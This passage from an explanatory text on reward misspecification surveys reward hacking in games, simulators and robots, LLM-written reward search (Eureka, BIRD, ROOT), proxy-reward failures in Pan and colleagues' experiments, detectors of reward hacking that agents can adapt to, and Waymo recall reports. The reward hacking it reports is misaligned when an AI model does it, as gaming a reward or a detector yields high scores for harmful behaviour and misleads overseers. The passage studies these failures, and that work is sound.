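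Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. They add that it is easy to miss one of these criteria. A potential function would not have fixed the error, because the designers used the height of the bottom face to measure success, not to guide learning towards it.

Players of the video game CoastRunners are supposed to win a boat race, and they also earn points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported on an agent trained with the game's score as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could steer the boat in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

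Krakovna and colleagues count the points for targets as reward shaping. By Clark and Amodei's account, which Dharna and colleagues reproduce, nobody designed the points for that purpose. The researchers used the existing score and assumed that it would reflect finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues draw the sensible lesson that one cannot judge a reward without considering its environment. If the targets had not reappeared, the same points would have drawn the boat along the course.

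They also report a case from the strategy game StarCraft II, where researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units. Some enemies have shields that regrow. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then shoot them down again, without destroying the enemy. With a potential function, the agents would have lost as many points when a shield regrew as they gained by shooting it down, so the cycle would have earned them nothing.

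### How experts tune rewards by hand

Few designers use potential functions, and most adjust their rewards until the robot does what they want. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Knox and colleagues also found trial-and-error reward design in their review of driving papers.

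Tuning a reward by trial and error risks overfitting it to a particular learning setup, meaning an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if another reward would do worse in that setup but better across a wider range of setups, judged by the true goal of the task rather than by the reward. An engineer who tries twenty rewards with one algorithm and keeps the best may have found a reward that suits the algorithm more than the task.

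Booth and colleagues studied how often this happens using a small game in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It must avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward for the game assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The plain reward gives 1 point whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

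They trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed the discount factor, γ, or the learning rate, which controls how strongly each experience changes the policy, and ranked the rewards again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward, which gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise, led to about 94,000 steps without hunger during training when γ was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when γ was 0.99.

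Changing the algorithm had similar effects. The rankings of 107 human-written rewards under four algorithms were mostly unrelated, and the closest pair of rankings scored 0.25. With one of these rewards, agents avoided hunger for about 232,000 of a million training steps under one algorithm and for 107 under another. A published comparison of two algorithms on a single reward may therefore reflect the choice of reward more than the difference between the algorithms.

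Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could for the same game, choosing their own reward, algorithm and settings. They call the participants experts, but most were students, and having taken a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward, yet 97% of participants added shaping. On average, they tried about four rewards.

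Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. The criterion was fairly broad, since a participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had rejected did clearly better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that produced about 138,000 steps without hunger under one of these algorithms, and submitted one that produced about 1,000.

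More seriously, 53% of the 30 participants submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing in at least one layout. The rewards of 25 participants were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when food and water were in opposite corners. A participant who tested only the adjacent-corner layout could watch the agent succeed and have no reason to change the reward.

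### Judging one state at a time

Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked, and 83% reasoned by ranking the states. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1. Being both is worst, so it gets −1, and the other two states get values in between. A learning algorithm, however, adds up these rewards over time, so a mediocre state that lasts can earn more in total than a good one that is hard to reach.

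One participant's reward gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, and earns about 0.5 per step. It could instead walk to the food, eat for about ten steps until it gets thirsty, and walk back thirsty. If we ignore discounting, the two strategies compare roughly as follows.

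| Distance to the food | Trip to the food and back | Staying at the water for as long |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 3 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 11.35 | 16 × 0.5 = 8 |
| 9 steps | 9 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 14.05 | 28 × 0.5 = 14 |

When the trip takes three steps, it clearly earns more reward than staying at the water. At nine steps it earns barely more, and only if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way out. The agent gets thirsty on about 61% of such trips and has to turn back unfed, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry. Booth and colleagues confirmed that this reward was valid when food and water were in adjacent corners and invalid when they were in opposite ones. The participant had remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go". Only 30% of participants made any such comment about how rewards accumulate.

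These results come from one small game, whose true goal anyone can write in one line. Household tasks have no such simple statement of the goal to check a reward against. The participants also had only four numbers to choose, while a real robot's reward may have a dozen weights.

### Handing the loop to a language model

Iterative reward design means proposing a reward, training on it, watching the result and revising the reward. Since a reward is usually a short program, a language model can propose and revise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, describes how this works in Eureka, a method that Ma and colleagues published in 2024.

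1. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions. It does not see the reward that comes with the simulator.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each reward.
3. Each policy attempts the task and gets a score, such as the share of attempts that succeed.
4. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy scored highest. It gives the language model the score and a summary of how each term in that reward changed during training.
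5. The language model writes new versions of the winning reward, and the loop starts again.

In one run, the model wrote eight rewards for training a robot arm to press a button, with terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it. After a million training steps with each reward, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. People could hardly have predicted this from the code, which is a good reason to try many rewards.

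Such methods often produce rewards that train better policies than handwritten rewards do. But the score in step 3, which someone still has to specify, now defines the task. The search favours rewards that train high-scoring policies. If the score leaves out contact force, the search will favour rewards that also leave it out whenever pressing harder raises the score. The search can also overfit rewards to a learning algorithm, as Booth and colleagues describe, because it usually tries every reward with the same one.

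Other methods differ mostly in how they compare and select rewards. CARD saves computation by first checking whether a new reward ranks stored successful runs above failed ones. REvolve keeps several groups of rewards, combines them, and scores them by human preferences between videos. Text2Reward lets a person type comments on the robot's behaviour. In RDA, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, rates how well the robot completed the task.

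### Six methods under the same conditions

These methods used different models, simulators and training budgets, so their published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a benchmark called BIRD to compare them under the same conditions. It tests Eureka, REvolve, CARD, RDA and two further methods, RF-Agent and R\*, on up to 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight rewards, except for CARD's, which trained only four.

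REvolve did best overall, but BIRD tested an automated version of it that used the benchmark's score in place of human preferences. RDA beat REvolve on the humanoid tasks, and none of the other methods was consistently better than the rest. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the model spent those rounds adjusting the weights.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

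- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its own work

The other 26 had small or uncertain effects. They included advice on reward engineering, a larger pool of surviving rewards and several of the researchers' own ideas. The researchers built two new methods by changing one choice at a time and stopping after 24 configurations, and these methods ranked first and second overall. They present the methods more as evidence that simple choices and a short search can achieve a lot than as finished tools.

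In a side experiment, they measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Closeness to the benchmark's reward did not predict the score either. The loop finds rewards that train well, but that does not mean it recovers the reward somebody had in mind.

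### High scores for harmful and absurd behaviour

To interpret the scores, two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked.

In Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, one policy controlled a robot arm that scratches a patient's itch. The policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but at one point the arm pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The reward already included terms for contact force, but they may have been weighted too lightly for a brief spike to lower the total over 1,000 steps by much.

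HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. On its walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The humanoids flailed as they moved forward. To check whether training was the cause, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the fault lies in the benchmark's reward.

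The table shows how well the raters' judgements of completion matched the benchmark scores. Agreement is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Both averages are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Agreement | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm moving objects) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
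| Assistax (care tasks) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Human raters and benchmark scores agree poorly on both Assistax and HumanoidBench, but for opposite reasons. On Assistax's care tasks, the raters were more generous than the benchmark because they could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place, let alone how hard. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark scores were higher than the raters' because they rewarded upright forward movement that no one would call walking. Neither human ratings nor benchmark scores can therefore be the standard for every task.

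The study had only two raters, both among its authors, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76. On clips that both had watched, the raters agreed fairly well about completion (0.83) and less well about naturalness (0.54). The result for the humanoids is much firmer, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident in every one.

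The study also compared the human ratings with those of Claude Opus 5, which acted as judge for the methods that had no access to the benchmark's score. On high-scoring policies, the model's ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on average, while the human ratings differed by about 0.23. A search guided by such a judge gets a weaker signal as its policies improve. Some of the judge's errors occurred because the camera angle hid the outcome in the clips it rated. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the clips themselves.

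### Searching with video and a memory

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) try to make a high reward correspond to the behaviour a person asked for. Their example is a robot dog that is supposed to trot, which means moving diagonally opposite legs together. The robot can earn a high reward for moving forward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind ones. This may not show in a summary of the training scores, but anyone who watches a video can see it.

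In ROOT, a video-language model describes how each trained policy's behaviour differs from what was requested. ROOT stores that description with the reward and the policy in a tree of past attempts. Before each revision, one language model proposes a change, another criticises it and a third settles on a plan. The plan can start from any earlier attempt, so the search can return to a partly successful reward if a later change makes the results worse.

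Across seven simulated tasks, three other video-language models gave ROOT's policies an average of 4.14 out of 5 for matching the request, against 3.56 for the best of five earlier methods. Human judges preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51% to 63% of comparisons, and the lower figure is close to chance. The memory seems to matter a lot. On three of the tasks, average movement accuracy fell from 51% to 11% without the history of past attempts, and to 2% without the video descriptions as well. But the reported variation comes from repeated runs of one selected policy rather than repeated searches, so luck in a single search could explain part of these gaps.

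ROOT's results also show that video judges can be badly wrong. The panel gave one earlier method, LAPP, 3.94 out of 5 for its trot, although its measured accuracy was 0%. That measure multiplies scores for staying upright, keeping speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly, so a zero for any one of them gives zero overall, but the panel still missed something important. The measured accuracy was incomplete too. When a four-legged robot had to crawl sideways, people preferred ROOT's policies to those of the earlier methods as a group, even though one of those methods scored higher for foot contacts.

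One of the trotting policies also worked on a real robot dog, where it kept the diagonal rhythm it had learned in simulation. This is encouraging, but trotting across a real floor is a much narrower test than doing a household chore.

### Rewards that run but teach nothing

Language models also write rewards from which policies learn too little to exploit them. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked several systems to write everything needed to train a robot, including what it observes, its reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. They counted how often the code ran and how often the trained robot did the task, over ten runs per task.

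Je-Gal and colleagues tested Claude Code, a programming agent running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, on writing rewards for a four-legged robot and a humanoid that had to walk and an arm that had to lift an object. Its code ran in nine of the ten attempts, but none of the resulting policies succeeded. Their own system, ARPG, determines the goal, the relevant variables and the constraints in that order, checks doubtful steps, and then writes the reward. It succeeded nine times out of ten with the four-legged robot, but only four times out of ten with the humanoid and the arm. Newer models may well do better.

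The failed rewards look reasonable at first sight. One of them multiplied the four-legged robot's forward speed by a score for facing the right way and another for staying upright. Suppose an untrained robot stumbles forward at 0.5 m/s and scores 0.3 on both. The reward for speed has a weight of 2, so the robot earns 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 points per step. If it also drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, it loses 0.15 points. A robot starts learning to walk by stumbling, but here stumbling loses more points than it earns. Adding the terms instead of multiplying them would have kept the reward for speed intact.

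For the lifting task, some rewards gave no points for height until the robot passed a strict test for grasping the object. This partly brings back the problem shaping was meant to solve, because a robot that has never grasped anything gets no signal about lifting. Other rewards were for moving in a fixed direction in the room but measured the robot's speed relative to its own body, so after a turn the robot could earn points for walking the wrong way.

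Je-Gal and colleagues found these faults by reading the reward functions of systems that had failed. Such failures are easy to notice because the robot does not walk or the object stays on the table. A humanoid that gets a high score by hopping backwards is much easier to miss if nobody watches the video.

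## Why training and testing do not reveal the error

When a reward is wrong only about something that never appears in training, the robot behaves in training exactly as it would under the right reward, so a video of the training does not show the error.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a wheeled robot earns 10 points for delivering a cup, loses 1 point per second and gets w points for each toy it drives over. The family's true reward has w = −5. The engineer did not think of toys, so the proxy reward has w = 0. The training rooms contain no toys, so every trajectory has the same return under both rewards, and more training in those rooms does not reveal the difference.

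In the family's home, a toy lies on the direct route. Driving over it takes 4 seconds and going round it takes 6.

| Route | Proxy return (w = 0) | True return (w = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Over the toy | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 |
| Round the toy | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

The robot drives over the toy. The detour takes 2 seconds longer, so the robot would take it only if w, the reward for hitting a toy, were below −2. The training rooms had no toys, so the robot would behave the same way there if w were −5, 0 or +3, although +3 would make it swerve to hit toys. The lava that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined poses the same problem, since it was also missing from training.

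This example assumes a robot that can use its reward to plan a route through a new room. A policy trained only in rooms without toys might drive over the toy even if its reward included the correct penalty, because the penalty would never have applied during training. Adding toys to the training rooms without changing the reward would only teach the robot to drive over them.

A robot that infers its reward from people faces the same ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several rewards often fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited. A person who demonstrates a thousand deliveries in rooms without toys provides no evidence about w. If they go round a toy once, the robot can infer that w is probably below −2, but not whether it is −3 or −50.

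When the transition rule changes, a learned reward that fits the training data can be wrong by any amount. Suppose the reward depends on the state, the action and the next state, but the training data depends only on the average reward for each action. On a dry training floor, braking always stops the robot, so a learned reward can assign any number to braking and sliding into a wall. Say the true reward is 0 for stopping and −20 for sliding, and the learned reward is 0 and +20. On a wet kitchen floor where half of all attempts to brake end in a slide, the average reward for braking is −10 under the true reward and +10 under the learned one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for any true reward and any chosen value, another reward fits such training data equally well but gives that value, on average, to every action whose outcomes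 differ in the new environment.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that none of the standard models of human behavior guarantees that a learned reward will lead to the right policy after the transition rule or discount factor changes. Changing only the starting position does not cause this problem.

More varied evidence can narrow the set of possible rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that one expert in one environment is not enough to determine the reward, but that several experts with the same reward and different transition rules can be, under certain conditions. In practice, it is hard to know what to vary, because an engineer who never thought of toys will probably change only things like the furniture layout.

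*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures how much return a policy could lose because of this ambiguity. For every reward that fits the evidence, it compares the policy's return in the new environment with the best possible return there. If the evidence only shows that w is between −5 and 0, driving over the toy could lose up to 4 − 1 = 3 points, and going round it could lose up to 6 − 4 = 2. Most existing methods pick one of the fitting rewards arbitrarily and do not estimate this loss, so the user can't tell whether the policy is safe to use.

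### Testing with the measure used in training

Suppose the engineer does put a toy in the test room. If the test measures the return under the proxy reward, the robot scores 6 for driving over the toy and 4 for going round it, so the faulty behaviour gets the higher score. To catch the fault, the engineer would have to count the toys the robot drives over, and an engineer who had thought of that would probably have included toys in the reward.

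In one StarCraft II experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, the reward rose during training and the researchers thought their agents were learning to win small battles. When they watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to move their units out of the area where they could control them. The simulator then handed the units back to the game's built-in computer player, which was fairly good at fighting, so counting victories would not have revealed the error.

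An independent measurement can expose such a fault. In an experiment from 2002, also described by Dharna and colleagues, an evolutionary algorithm rewired a real circuit to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. The score depended on how stable the signal looked over 2 milliseconds, and one circuit scored almost perfectly. The researchers then used an oscilloscope and saw that the signal's frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver and was amplifying signals from nearby computers. In another building, it would presumably have picked up different signals or none.

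The gap between reward and real performance can be large. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a model trained to answer questions about charts, with a reward that checked only the format of its answers. The reward rose by a factor of 4.7, but accuracy by only 1.1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log real task measures separately from the training reward. It gives the example of a drone that earns points for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. A battery log would reveal this problem, which the coverage score does not measure.

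This is good advice, but it only helps with quantities that someone thinks to log, and a total can hide even those. In the BIRD benchmark, for example, a care robot pressed dangerously hard on a patient and still earned most of the reward.

### Simulators with the same gaps

Robots often train in simulation, and a simulator includes only the objects and effects that somebody built into it. An engineer who leaves a glass out of the reward may also leave it out of the simulated kitchen, or model it as a cylinder that can't break.

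Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, describes a robot rewarded for putting a cup of water in the right place on a table. The reward does nothing to stop the robot from spilling water on electronic equipment. Many people would notice a spill at once, but if the simulator treats the full cup as a single solid object, the water cannot spill, and even a careful person watching a video of the simulation would not see the error.

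The rules for ending an attempt can also hide behaviour. Simulated humanoids usually restart when their torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Dharna and colleagues include an account from researchers who removed this rule while searching for as many ways of walking as possible. The researchers had assumed a humanoid could not move forward if its feet never touched the ground. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its feet in the air almost all the time. Tests that kept the height rule could not have shown this behaviour, but it could appear in use, because a robot that falls over in a kitchen does not restart automatically.

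Simulators can also contain things that reality doesn't. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs, and even made fireballs disappear as they formed. Because the trick doesn't exist in the real game, only a test there could have shown that the agent's high score was worthless. Further tests inside the neural network would have confirmed the score.

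### Rare failures and small tests

Even a realistic test with the right measure can miss a failure that happens rarely. If a robot fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. After 40 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/40, or 7.5% (the exact figure is 7.2%).

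The table shows what these bounds would mean for 1,000 robots that each deliver ten cups a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 750 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test does not rule out a rate that high. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Forty deliveries in the same room are closer to one trial repeated forty times than to forty independent trials. Even 30,000 deliveries in rooms without toys give no upper bound on how often the robot would drive over toys in rooms that have them.

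A low average failure rate can also hide consistent failure in a few homes. Suppose that one home in fifty has a toy on the robot's route and that the robot always drives over it. The failure rate is then 2% overall but 100% in the homes with a toy. A test with one delivery in each of 40 randomly chosen homes would have about a 45% chance of including no failures (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45).

### Policies too weak to find the flaw

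A test can also come too early, before the policy is capable enough to exploit the wrong reward. Pan and colleagues studied this with nine misspecified proxy rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic in which the policy chose how strict social distancing should be, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid.

They trained policies on each proxy reward and scored them with the true reward. To vary how capable the policies were, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

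| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
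| Pandemic | No term for political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The best-known result comes from the proxy that rewards average speed. The policy controls cars that have to join a busy highway from a ramp. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, but larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

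Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 m/s, and one more car can join them only if everyone slows to 28 m/s. If it merges, the average speed is 28 m/s. If it stays stopped on the ramp, its speed counts as zero and the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6 m/s. The proxy reward is therefore higher when the car stays on the ramp, although its passengers never arrive. A small policy that cannot find this strategy looks safer than it is.

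In the pandemic environment, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but people faced strict rules before they could see any sign of an outbreak. Pan and colleagues counted that as a political cost, which the proxy left out. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more of the drug. The true reward was the patient's expected cost, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. One avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks used so much more insulin that their treatment cost more overall.

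These choices of true reward are debatable. Many patients would pay for the lower risk, and a government might accept the political damage from acting early. The stranded car is a more convincing example because almost nobody would defend leaving it stranded.

In four of the nine cases, the true reward fell sharply at some network size, when the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Engineers could predict a steady decline by testing a few sizes and extending the trend, but they may get no warning of a sudden drop if they test a small network and then install a larger one.

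Besides network size, finer control and longer training could also lower the true reward. When the traffic policy could control acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. On Riverraid, when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks had not lowered the true reward. Longer training did, but only after first improving both rewards, so a test halfway through training could have shown no problem.

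Comparing the proxy and true rewards on a sample of runs is not a reliable check either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two across 30 runs, for policies very early in training and for fully trained ones. The correlation was lower after training but still high, and reward hacking occurred in some cases where it was clearly positive. Only one tested case, the merging task with average speed as its proxy, had a negative correlation.

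More capable policies did not always do worse. When shooting was penalized in Riverraid, larger networks shot less but survived longer, so they scored more points in the original game. But some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

### Looking for a change in behaviour

An engineer who cannot measure the true reward can still look for unusual behaviour. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for detectors that check a new policy against one people have judged acceptable. At regular points in a run of the new policy, the detector compares how likely each policy is to choose each action. A large difference suggests that the new policy may have switched to undesirable behaviour.

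The table shows how often three detectors gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Over the run, one detector averages the Jensen-Shannon distance between probability distributions, and another averages the Hellinger distance. The third uses the difference between the largest and smallest Hellinger distances.

| Task and fault | Average, Jensen-Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
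|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured in too small an area | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, no political cost | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and the two averages were close to guessing on the stranded car. An engineer would have to know the fault in advance to choose the right detector. The samples were also small. The pandemic task had 6 problematic policies and 7 acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so 88.1% means that 37 pairs were in the right order. One of the researchers decided which policies were problematic, and they left out the ambiguous ones.

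A more basic limit is that the method detects differences from the trusted policy, not harm. A policy that does the task better will also differ from the trusted one. If both policies drive over toys, the detector will find no difference in that behavior.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) later tested detection on a larger scale in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They ran automated detectors for six kinds of reward hacking on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. Their countermeasures reduced the frequency of reward hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled experiments, so nearly half remained even in the best case. They found the trade-offs harder in practice, partly because of false alarms and because agents can adapt to the detector.

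Other studies also suggest that stronger agents find flaws that weaker ones miss. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 agent that had to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more than earlier methods. When the researchers watched it play, they saw that it stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then appeared to change shape at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the game registered a success. Earlier agents had trained in the same environment without finding this trick.

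Skill can also lead an agent away from a loophole. In an experiment in the game Minecraft, also in Dharna and colleagues' collection, an agent found a way to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The agent earned the reward for the item but could not use the item. Agents that had learned to craft properly could earn much more from later tasks that needed real tools, so the trick was no longer worthwhile for them. A wrong reward for one step may therefore do less harm if later rewards depend on doing that step properly.

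The most recent evidence comes from software. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system of AI agents whose training environments were audited before training began, but still needed 305 fixes during training, across 114 collections of environment code. One environment for repairing software contained the correct repair in its version history, where an agent could look it up. The faults were in environments as well as rewards, but they show that a careful check can miss many faults before a capable agent starts exploring.

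### Driverless cars on public roads

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, simulators, games and software. The circuit that became a radio was real hardware, but it was in a laboratory. Pan and colleagues' cars, patients and epidemic were all simulated.

Driverless cars provide some evidence from actual use. In the United States, companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the robotaxi company Waymo filed four relevant reports between 2024 and 2026. Each time, Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank or marked it as not reported. The descriptions of the defects are more informative, and one clearly attributes the defect to the priorities the car was following. Four reports from one company are too few to estimate how common such failures are, let alone in homes or warehouses.

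According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights but sometimes drove on before the lights went off. Waymo had designed its software to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In these encounters, the software moved the car because it calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Keeping out of a bus's way is a sensible aim, but waiting while children may be crossing should come first.

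The aim had been in the software for some time, but it did not cause this behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Tests of earlier versions could therefore have passed with the wrong priority already in place. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus took precedence. The report does not describe a learned reward, so the priority may have been a handwritten rule.

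A year later, the problem was still under investigation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query does not establish that the update failed, and the later incidents may have another cause.

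In a second case, the fault may lie in the software's priorities, its perception or both. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. According to the report, the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them, which suggests a perception error. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes, and the report does not rule out either explanation for these.

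Waymo's June update improved its cars' recognition of construction zones and gave a higher priority to avoiding them. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off freeways.

The other two cases are weaker evidence. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) does not explain why the car continued. Its priorities may have been wrong, since it had detected the water, but it could also have misjudged the depth or its chances of getting through.

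In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix while pulling over. *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) reports that the car was travelling at 8 mph through an alley where the poles stood level with the road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the software had given the pole "a low damage score". The report places this score in the perception system, although it resembles a reward with too small a penalty. The collision also required a map with no hard edge between the pole and the road, a planned path through the pole, and no other object nearby that the car would have avoided. A test would have revealed the fault only if it combined all these conditions.

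## Acting cautiously on a reward that may be incomplete

A test without toys cannot reveal a missing penalty for driving over them, but a robot can still allow for an incomplete reward. One way is to work out which rewards the engineer might have intended and avoid behaviour that would be bad under any of them. Another is to add a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings.

### The written reward as evidence

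Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the first approach in 2017 and called it inverse reward design. A robot normally treats the written reward as the definition of its task. In inverse reward design, it treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the training environment. For instance, if no training room contained a toy, the lack of a penalty for hitting toys is almost no evidence about whether the designer minds.

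They compare this to the way people interpret language. "Some of the apples are red" usually implies that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The robot similarly considers what other reward function the designer could have written.

Write w* for the weights of the true reward, w̃ for the weights the designer wrote and M̃ for the training environment. As before, φ(ξ) stands for the feature totals of a trajectory ξ. The model assumes that designers are good but imperfect at choosing rewards, so the probability that they write w̃ is

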